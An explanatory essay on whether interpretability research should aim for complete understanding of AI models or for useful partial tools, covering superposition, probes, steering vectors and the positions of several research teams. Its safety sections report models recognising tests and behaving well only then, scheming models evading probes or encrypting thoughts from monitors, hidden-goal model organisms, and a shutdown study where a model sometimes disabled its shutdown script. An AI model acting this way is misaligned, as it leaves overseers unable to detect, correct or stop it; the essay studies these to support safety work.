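# How ambitious should AI interpretability be? The debate between complete understanding and useful partial tools

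## What interpretability studies and where its goals divide

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand how an AI model produces its behaviour. Its best-known part, mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's internals, meaning the numbers that make up the model and those it computes while it runs. Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Some want a complete, reverse-engineered account of how a model works, a goal they call ambitious interpretability. Others practise what they call pragmatic interpretability, using whatever partial understanding helps with a chosen problem and judging it by results on that problem. A third group doubts that studying the internals is the right approach. The dispute matters mostly for safety. A model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly later, so people on all sides would like some evidence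 beyond the tests.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. Each layer is made up of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes part of the input to the next layer. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

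A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to each list. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons process the result. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a single neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers. The last step converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

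The developers of a language model choose the network's layout, the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next token more probable. What the finished weights compute is a by-product of that process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand this computation and do not need to. On its site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

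A developer can print out every weight and activation in a model, but the numbers come without labels, and the method they carry out may not be one a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned addition in which the total wraps round, like hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract a full turn if necessary. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves, and researchers recognised this only afterwards.

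### Features and circuits

According to the review, reverse engineering has three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the first step. The basic term is *feature*, a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah gives examples from image models, where a feature may be a detector for cars, curves or floppy ears. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. If a car detector receives large positive weights from a wheel detector and a window detector, those three features and the weights between them form a small circuit.

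In the simplest case, one neuron corresponds to one feature, but often it does not. The most famous exception, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If they are common, researchers can't get a list of the things a network represents just by listing its neurons.

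Many researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of possible activations. A list of two activations is a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature can correspond to any direction in that space, including one that involves many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express this as a sum. If features 1 and 2 have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. They also say that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they offer three working definitions without committing to any.

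### Three features in two dimensions

Directions make it possible to store more features than there are neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features and only two numbers to keep them in. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a plane, 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We store a set of features by multiplying each arrow by the strength of its feature and adding the results. We read a feature back by measuring how far the stored point extends along that feature's arrow (multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products). An arrow measured along itself gives 1, and along either of the others it gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

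Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The stored point is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, traces of feature 1 in places that belong to its neighbours. A ReLU sets them to zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly what went in. With features 1 and 2 both active the result is worse:

| Strengths stored | Readings | After the cut-off at zero |
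|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are both active at full strength, each is recovered at half strength. A weak feature can disappear when a strong one is also active, and three equally strong features cancel completely.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active one time in a hundred, independently of the others, then when any feature is active, more than one is active only about 1% of the time. The network can therefore represent a third feature with almost no interference. If each is active half the time, more than one is active in four out of seven such cases, and the scheme is nearly useless. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained small networks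 to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and recover them. With twenty features and five dimensions, a network kept only the five most important features when all of them were constantly active. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them, at overlapping angles.

The example also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. Each of the three features changes the first coordinate of the stored point when active, so nobody could tell from that number alone what it stands for. But Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Cammarata now holds that the field misread its early evidence for superposition.

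### Dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

If features do overlap in this way, researchers have to infer them from the activations. In the plane above, rarely active features would produce a cloud of points lying mostly along three spokes. Older methods that summarise a cloud by its main axes can return at most two directions there, because a plane has only two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder can return more. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its first half decides which entries are active and how strongly, and its second half adds up the corresponding directions. Training rewards a close copy of the original activations and penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry will be a feature. The reconstruction error is the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce,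 and it may contain something important.

A probe is much simpler. It is a small classifier, usually just a weighted sum with a threshold. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as truthful and untruthful statements, record the model's activations, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. Probes take little compute, but they detect correlations. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image model with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a dog-head detector in the next. A probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector" because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well, even though that layer may have no dog-head feature yet.

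Steering vectors change a model's behaviour rather than read it. One way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs shifts its behaviour one way, and subtracting it shifts the behaviour the other way. Successful steering does not explain why the vector has this effect.

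### A scale of goals

These tools serve very different aims, and much of the disagreement is about which aims deserve the effort. The aims can be ordered from most to least demanding.

The most ambitious goal is a complete account of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes the goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work", and concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. Success would at least let someone replace the model's parts with descriptions of them and run the descriptions without losing performance. It would also let them predict what the model would do with an input nobody had tried. Sharkey and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of understanding, which is using knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour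 "even on arbitrary inputs" or to achieve "other practical goals". Researchers who seek complete understanding and those who seek useful partial tools can both accept that definition, so it doesn't settle their disagreement.

A somewhat less demanding goal is assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Researchers would not have to explain how the model writes sonnets if they could show that nothing in it produces, for instance, deliberate deception. Olah wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, so one overlooked mechanism for lying would make it false. For that reason, Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list all of a model's features. They expected the list to include some unpleasant ones, since a model that represents the world has to represent lying too. Success would be more like showing that deception features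 play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its user.

Some researchers aim to explain chosen behaviours faithfully rather than everything a model does. They pick one behaviour, identify the parts of the model responsible, and check the explanation by intervening on those parts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature causes much of the drop on these questions,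 but part of the drop remains unexplained, and the study covers only this one behaviour.

Reliable detection of particular faults requires even less explanation. A detector succeeds if it catches a high share of real cases with few false alarms, including on material unlike its training examples. Measuring this requires cases with known answers, such as those from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to turn activations into readable text and back again. Automated investigators did better with this tool than without it on a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model. The researchers also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found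 signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. They had no known answer to compare this finding against, so they checked it with independent methods.

The least demanding goal is useful control with little understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, take their leading example from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector for that recognition from one contrasting pair of prompts. When they subtracted the vector, the rate rose to about 8%. An intervention succeeds at this level if it changes the behaviour as intended and changes little else. The second condition is harder to check because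 a clumsy intervention could itself produce bad behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues consider ruling this out a core difficulty.

The goals on this scale divide most sharply after the second. The first two, a complete account and an assurance of absence, require claims about everything a model might do, while the other three concern something a researcher has picked out in advance. Ambitious interpretability aims for the first two, and pragmatic interpretability works mostly on the other three. Both programmes include faithful accounts of single behaviours. Gao treats small, rigorously tested circuits as progress towards full understanding, while Nanda and colleagues accept an explanation as pragmatic work if it bears on a goal they care about and yields a prediction that could fail.

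### The dispute in dates

The positions took shape over three and a half years.

- **24 May 2023:** Olah described a complete set of features as a speculative route to claims about all of a model's behaviour, and called this ambition a "north star" for his team's research.
- **26 March 2025:** The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.
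- **1 December 2025:** Nanda and colleagues, of the same team, announced that they had turned from complete reverse engineering to pragmatic interpretability.
- **December 2025:** Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, defended full understanding as a goal worth a large bet.
- **October 2026:** Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers can now understand most neurons in modern models directly, without first untangling them.
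- **3 December 2026:** Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team had moved its main focus from fully understanding networks' mechanisms towards safety work with a likely effect at once or within 6 to 18 months.

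## The case for aiming at complete understanding

In spring 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on superposition, and outsiders could not easily see how untangling overlapping features would lead to an account of a whole model. Olah wrote *Interpretability Dreams* partly to explain the connection. He called it an informal note, took most of its ideas from earlier papers, and warned that it was far from clear that any of it would be possible. Later defences of complete understanding share its central bet that careful knowledge of small parts can add up to an understanding of the whole.

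### Building up from small parts

Olah admits that starting with single features and weights is "a very strange decision" when people's real worries are about lying and manipulation. He says he starts there because it is easy to fool yourself about neural networks. Searching directly for a deception detector could go wrong in the same way as a probe that finds a "dog detector" a layer too early. Claims about small circuits are safer because a researcher can check them by working through the weights. If the circuit is small enough, the check is close to mathematics.

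Olah hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break any statement about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits, though he did not expect them to do so every day. Similarly, programmers seldom read the machine instructions their code turns into, but they can when they need to check a claim about what a program does.

The obvious difficulty is size. A large language model has millions of neurons and, if superposition is common, many more features than that. Olah argues that a network has far too many possible states to examine one at a time, since even a hundred features that are each either on or off allow more than 10³⁰ combinations. Splitting the activations into features reduces the job to understanding a hundred things separately. But a list of millions or billions of features is again too long to read, so he concludes that the features need some higher-level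 organisation of their own.

He had evidence of such organisation, nearly all of it from image models. Features in those models often come in families, such as detectors for one shape at different angles, sizes or hues, and the weights between families vary in the same regular way. Someone who understands one member and how the family varies more or less understands them all. Language models showed a hint of this in neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, a family with two variables. In image networks with separate branches, related neurons also gathered in the same branch, and a small follow-up experiment found a similar grouping in the weights of a network without branches. The pattern broke down in later layers. Olah attributed this to superposition, which would tend to scatter related features, and expected the structure to reappear once researchers could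 undo it. For language models, he was therefore extrapolating from image networks and the hint from token neurons.

Olah also hoped that different networks learn the same features, so that work on one model would carry over to the next and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. Otherwise, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope "they stop changing every year". He wanted a theory of small parts to predict surprises at large scale, as the physics of molecules explains why the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. His one example was induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They can cause a visible bump in the curve of a language model's error during training.

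AI systems might do much of the work, and Olah thought this could turn out to be necessary, but he preferred interpretability that people could carry out themselves. This was partly a matter of taste, as he compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. His more serious concern was about trusting one AI to audit another, because a fault in the auditor could make interpretability and other safety methods fail at the same time.

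Olah thought the plan had "a significant chance of not working". He also thought that researchers in such a young field would learn more by following their own taste than by working backwards from safety goals. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability recommend nearly the opposite. Olah's team has since changed its approach.

### Why not take the quicker gains?

When Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, the goal of complete understanding already had opponents. Google DeepMind's team had announced its turn to pragmatic work that same month, so Gao had to explain why anyone should pass up results available sooner. He was giving his own views, not OpenAI's.

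His first argument is a comparison of two ways to find a bug in a program. One is to add lines that print a few values, run the program again and guess. Each run gives a little information about whatever the programmer thought to print, and the programmer may form a wrong picture of what the program is doing. The other is to use a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its state. Programmers who switch to a debugger often discover several false assumptions at once, including some they had not noticed making.

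The comparison matters most for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims behind good behaviour. Suppose one model is honest and another behaves honestly whenever it detects a test. As long as both keep passing, researchers cannot tell them apart by running more tests. The difference must lie somewhere in the models' computation, and Gao wants tools good enough to find it there.

The debugger analogy assumes a lot. A software debugger shows variables that a programmer named and source code that a programmer wrote, and a network has neither. People also use debuggers on programs they only partly understand. One reply to Gao objected that a plan for better debugging would look quite different from the plan in the post, and that full human understanding is unattainable anyway.

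Gao's second argument is that a safety method has to keep working as AI changes. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will probably look very different from present models, in ways nobody can yet describe. People who know why a method works are more likely to see which changes would break it. Gao compares using a method without that knowledge to fixing software by switching "vaguely relevant sounding config options" until the program runs. The program may then run for years or fail at the next update, and whoever fixed it cannot predict which.

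Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests. If they knew exactly where the model computes the judgement that it is in a test, and which later parts use the result, they could check whether a new model makes the judgement in the same way before relying on this method again. Without that knowledge, if they subtracted a vector from the new model and saw no misbehaviour, they could not tell whether the model was safe or the vector had failed to suppress its recognition of the test.

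This seems to me Gao's best argument, though it doesn't fully support his conclusion. The researchers in the example need to understand one mechanism thoroughly, but they need to understand the model completely only if some unexamined part could make the same judgement in another way.

### Measuring progress without a finished definition

Gao argues that a field can make progress without a firm definition of its goal. He says research on AI capabilities has moved very fast without an agreed definition of general intelligence, because it had measurements that could improve. He proposes two kinds of measurement for interpretability.

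The first test measures feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, for example "words for colours". They then use the explanation alone to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token of a new text. They run the model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones and see how much worse it performs. Suppose the model's average error is normally 3.0 and rises to 5.0 if they wipe out the layer. If the error with the predicted activations is 4.5, the explanations have recovered a quarter of what the layer contributes. The test is hard because an explanation can be broadly right and still predict activations poorly. "Words for colours" doesn't specify how strongly the feature should respond to "crimson", or to "feeling blue", and small errors add up over thousands of features.

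The second kind measures circuit faithfulness, and Gao's preferred test is causal scrubbing. An explanation of a circuit implies that certain differences between inputs do not matter to certain parts. For example, if one part registers only whether the subject of a sentence is plural, it should not matter whether the subject is "dogs" or "neighbours". So researchers take that part's activations from a sentence about neighbours and insert them while the model processes a sentence about dogs. They make every such swap the explanation permits. If performance holds up, the explanation has passed a severe test. If it drops, some part was carrying information the explanation left out.

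Gao reports that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. He finds this somewhat encouraging because it leaves the field plenty of room to improve. In practice, researchers use weaker tests and try to move to stricter ones. For instance, in their work on small models with few connections, Gao's team tested circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values, which is an easier test to pass than full causal scrubbing.

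A test that every method fails completely can't show which method is better, though, so all the useful feedback comes from the weaker tests. Methods could improve steadily on those and still score zero on the strongest tests for a long time. Gao also points out that a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a circuit that looks no more impressive than last year's, and few people want to publish that. He asks the field to give more credit for rigour, a change that no metric can bring about.

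### From a small model to the next one

Even a perfect account of a tiny model would be of little direct use for safety, but Gao expects it to help researchers understand larger ones. If they had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, studying it would show them how to make an interpretable version of GPT-2, its larger successor. They might find the same small patterns throughout the model, and could then build more efficient methods that assume those patterns are present. For this reason he defends methods that could never run on a frontier model. Slow methods that rely on very few assumptions are a good way to learn which assumptions faster methods can safely make.

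Gao allows for other routes. Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models, and other researchers are looking for mathematical theories of how networks learn that don't involve circuits. But it is still a prediction that researchers can work up from small models to large ones. Gao could not point to an interpretable GPT-1, and even GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. He concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" and argues that research exists to make large bets with large payoffs.

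### Signals that wear out

A commenter who agreed with Gao added that many practical safety methods amount to finding a signal of bad behaviour and then selecting or training models that show less of it. The commenter argued that this limits the methods, because a model can show less of the signal either by behaving better or by behaving just as badly in a way the signal misses.

The ceiling comes from the deceptive models that a probe cannot catch. Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 20 are deceptive, and a probe that catches 90% of deceptive models with no false alarms. They discard the 18 it catches and keep 82, of which two are deceptive. The share of deceptive models has fallen from 20% to about 2.4%, but the probe cannot catch the remaining two, so running it again achieves nothing. Training a model directly against the probe is worse, because hiding deception from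 the probe earns the same reward as removing it. The commenter likewise thinks that selection degrades a signal more slowly than training does.

The commenter argues that deeper understanding should ultimately let developers achieve more, because they could find out what had gone wrong and correct the cause. The commenter also suggests that deeper understanding may be harder for a model to evade, even under the same optimisation pressure. This second claim is less secure, because developers can also optimise against a thorough account of a model, and the commenter offers no experiment comparing deeper and shallower understanding.

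Another reply raised the starker possibility that a sufficiently capable model might encrypt its thoughts so that monitors could not read them. A complete account would in principle have some advantage here, because a model that acts on its encrypted thoughts must contain the means of decoding them, and full reverse engineering would have to uncover those means.

The first commenter also thinks that ambitious work could still succeed before it is needed, because some research programmes look promising, powerful AI may be more than a few years away, and AI systems may do much of the work. The commenter calls a programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. The commenter thinks pragmatic interpretability is great and objects only to the whole field moving to it.

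### A medical scan for models

Eight months before Gao's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the aim of interpretability research to an MRI scan in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). A developer would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, train it further to correct them, and scan it again, much as a doctor follows a patient's progress. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

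On the scale from complete accounts down to simple control, that goal belongs with the reliable detection of faults. It falls well short of the full reverse engineering that Gao defends, though it covers far more faults than any single probe. It also requires finding only "most" problems, whereas an assurance that a model will never lie allows no exceptions. A scan that found fifteen of a model's twenty serious problems would meet the target, but any of the other five might be the one that did the damage.

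Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei hopes for more. He describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, and perhaps being able to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Either would require close to complete understanding, and researchers were far from that. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, researchers had found about 3% of Sonnet's concepts at most.

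Amodei also made a longer-term bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described the situation as a race and urged other companies to put more into the research. Lindsey lists Anthropic's present priorities as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. These are much closer to the 2027 target than to Olah's complete set of features.

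Amodei also worries that signals will become less reliable with use. He recommends treating interpretability like a test set, the examples researchers hold back from training so they can test the model fairly. In his view, developers should hesitate to train a production model on what the tools find, and should not consult the tools too often during a single training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. This would keep a partial tool useful for longer without requiring a complete understanding of the model.

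### Grounds for optimism

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* takes a hopeful view of whether complete understanding is feasible. Its author, Eric Ho, has a stake in the answer because he founded Goodfire, an interpretability company. His main argument is that neural networks should be easier to understand than cells. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things from imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows.

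Ho adds that networks have turned out to be more orderly than they look. Some language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Ho expects methods that find structure without human labels to improve with more computing power, as such methods have elsewhere in machine learning. He also points out that hardly anyone has tried, estimating that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time.

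The comparison with biology supports putting effort into interpretability more than it supports aiming for complete understanding. Full access to a network solves the problem of measurement, but researchers still have to know what to look for, and biologists have done most of their useful work without a complete account of even one cell. The same is largely true of the practical successes described in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which include a leading image classifier from 2013 and better language-model designs that grew out of the discovery of induction heads. They are good evidence that looking inside networks is useful, but each came from understanding only part of a network.

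Goodfire also wants more than safety from the research. Ho's "north star" is to explain, debug and intentionally design the most capable models. He cites the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before release that something was off, and better tools might have helped them find the cause. In an essay on intentional design, Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when developers further shape a model that has already learned from its main body of data.

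Ho acknowledges in his written statement that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. But in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028. Alex Gibson, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone will have even one fully understandable model by then, but still supports the ambitious work. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools rest on assumptions about how networks arrange their activations. If researchers rigorously understood a small system, they could test those assumptions against it.

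## The case for partial understanding judged by its uses

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind used to share Gao's goal. They hoped that reverse engineering networks would eventually make AI safer, but in practice they worked mainly toward a deep general understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they announced that they had given up this goal. They now choose problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well.

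### Why the team changed course

Researchers can now run experiments on several safety problems that they could once only imagine. They had speculated for years about AI that behaves differently when it recognises a test, but saw only faint signs of it before 2025. Newer models clearly do this. They also show hints of scheming and sometimes exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Researchers have also become better at making model organisms, for example by training a model on invented documents until it acquires a hidden goal.

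Progress on reverse engineering had also disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders still left a reconstruction error that did not seem to be going away. Experiments that disable part of a network were hard to interpret because other parts often compensate for the loss. A modern model may also write a long chain of reasoning, picking each token partly by chance, and call outside software as it does so, which leaves much more to explain than a single pass through the network. Some researchers were building networks designed to be readable, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for frontier models.

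Nanda and colleagues think networks contain some orderly structure, which accounts for the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the orderly structure and made almost no progress on the rest. If they are right, this would help explain why partial tools can work while every method fails Gao's strictest tests, where an explanation loses marks for whatever it leaves out. But the messy rules could still include a dangerous tendency. The team is content to ignore those rules, or to put a limit on how much they could matter, and says its change of course doesn't depend on this view of networks.

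Nanda, the team's leader, was blunter the next day in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He contrasted subtracting a single vector, which had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding, which he called "all basically fucking useless". That verdict is fair for this one case but too harsh for the field as a whole. In the same talk, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders, which his team had taken up in 2024 as a possible route to complete understanding, were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of.

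### One bet among several

Nanda and colleagues make narrower claims in the written post. They describe ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and say interpretability researchers can have an impact without it. They think the next researcher deciding what to work on would probably do more good by testing ideas on safety-related tasks with modern models. They do not say that reverse engineering is useless or that anyone should stop doing it, and they cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

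Nanda and colleagues expect more disagreement over how to judge ambitious work. They think it should have to show results on tasks, like any other approach, and they don't count a smaller approximation error as a result. Suppose a new method raises the share of a network's performance that survives one of Gao's tests from 40% to 60%. Gao would call this progress, but Nanda and colleagues would want to know what the method lets people do that they couldn't do before.

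The advice to the marginal researcher depends on what everyone else is doing, which the team admits is hard to tell. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of technical AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page gave an estimate of 100 to 200 for ambitious work. The boundary between the two is loose, and Lee Sharkey is listed under both. But even the low estimate for reverse engineering is well above the high estimate for pragmatic work, which fits the team's impression that pragmatic work was neglected in 2025. Whether it was too neglected also depends on how valuable each kind of work is, which a head count doesn't measure.

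The post also answers the question "Aren't you just giving up?" with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes", because the team has abandoned complete reverse engineering. But the team's actual goal was always for AGI to go well, and it feels "great" about that because it considers the new approach more promising and near-complete understanding unnecessary.

One commenter wanted more scientific work, whose success people could recognise in advance, and preferred not to rely on engineering, which might reduce the danger only if people "get lucky". Another replied that partial methods could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could know beforehand that the methods had solved the problem. The two were arguing about safety research in general, but the point applies to interpretability too, because a developer with only partial tools may have a safe model without being able to establish that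 it is safe.

Nanda and colleagues also name two beliefs behind their approach. The first is that the main priority is for AGI to go well. Someone who only wants to understand networks has less need to connect each project to safety, though the team would still urge them to check ideas against objective tasks. The second is that research should produce useful results within about ten years. This is only partly a prediction about when AGI will arrive. The team believes that even if AGI were 20 years away, long-term progress would break down into shorter steps and research would move faster with regular feedback. It also gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years, because work done now could matter most in that case. The team says either belief is enough to motivate some of the approach.

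### From a distant goal to a task for today

A project in the team's style starts with an account of how it could help AGI go well. The researchers use this account to choose a "North Star", an important intermediate goal. The goal usually concerns future models, so they cannot test it directly and instead choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model. They then ask whether success on the proxy task would make them more confident of reaching the North Star.

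The team cites a project it supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang. Developers shape a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples. Sometimes every example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. For the proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained an unwanted cue, and tried to stop the model from learning that cue without changing the data.

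Several ideas failed, including one that altered the training signal. The method that worked finds the directions in the activations that correspond to the unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning. It could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers needed to understand enough of the model's internals to know which directions to remove, but they did not need a full account of how the model processed the examples.

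A proxy task can mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that planned its lies more carefully. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy without meeting the real goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

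Nanda and colleagues apply this standard to work they admire. In an experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Finding the goal was a practical task that also tested their understanding of the model. But the teams also had a dataset that included the suspicious training documents. Some solutions amounted to a clever search through those documents, and Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real model with a goal nobody had planted.

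Once there is a proxy task, the team starts with the simplest methods: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. Another simple method is the prefill attack, in which researchers force a model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Researchers should design something more elaborate only when these methods have failed. The team would still welcome a very complicated method from ambitious reverse engineering if it verifiably solved an important task. The rule is mainly meant to counter researchers' fondness for clever techniques, which the team says it shares.

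### From "and" to "or"

Much of the work no longer looks like mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. They explain what they have added with a table that divides research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to understand the model's behaviour.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering a model or using probes to monitor misuse |
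| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team used to do only mechanistic interpretability research. It now also does mechanistic work with other aims and interpretability work that isn't mechanistic, and leaves out only standard machine learning. The vector that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the first kind of added work, because its main purpose was to control the model. Reading a model's reasoning to find out why it misbehaved is an example of the second.

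This is a large change of subject, and it makes "pragmatic interpretability" a slightly odd name, since part of the work does not try to understand anything. Nanda and colleagues say the label doesn't matter. They argue that people trained in mechanistic interpretability know how to work with activations and have practice testing several explanations of a confusing result. They think these skills are useful for many safety problems that don't involve reverse-engineering a network.

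### The shutdown study

The team's clearest example is an investigation that did not examine the model's internals. It concerned an experiment in which a model solves mathematics problems at a computer terminal, running a command called next_task to get each new one. The instructions warn the model that a shutdown will occur after one of these commands, before it has finished all the problems. The script that carries out the shutdown is on the same computer, and the model can disable it. Models sometimes did so, even when the instructions included the words "please let us shut you down".

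Gemini 2.5 Pro had two conflicting instructions. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes gave the problems priority, which can look like an attempt to stay switched on. The researchers found the conflict by reading what the model had written while working. They began there because methods that use internals took substantial resources to apply to such a large model. Their goal was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned is misaligned or has a harmless explanation.

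If this explanation was right and the model was confused about which instruction came first, stating the order clearly should end the resistance. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence over everything else, Gemini complied every time, so they had their answer and ended the investigation.

The result is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear order, at least in this setting. It is weaker evidence that confusion fully explained the model's behavior. The new wording removed an ambiguity, but it was also a firmer command, and a model with a mild preference for continuing might have obeyed it too. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by, for example, making the command firmer without saying which instruction took priority.

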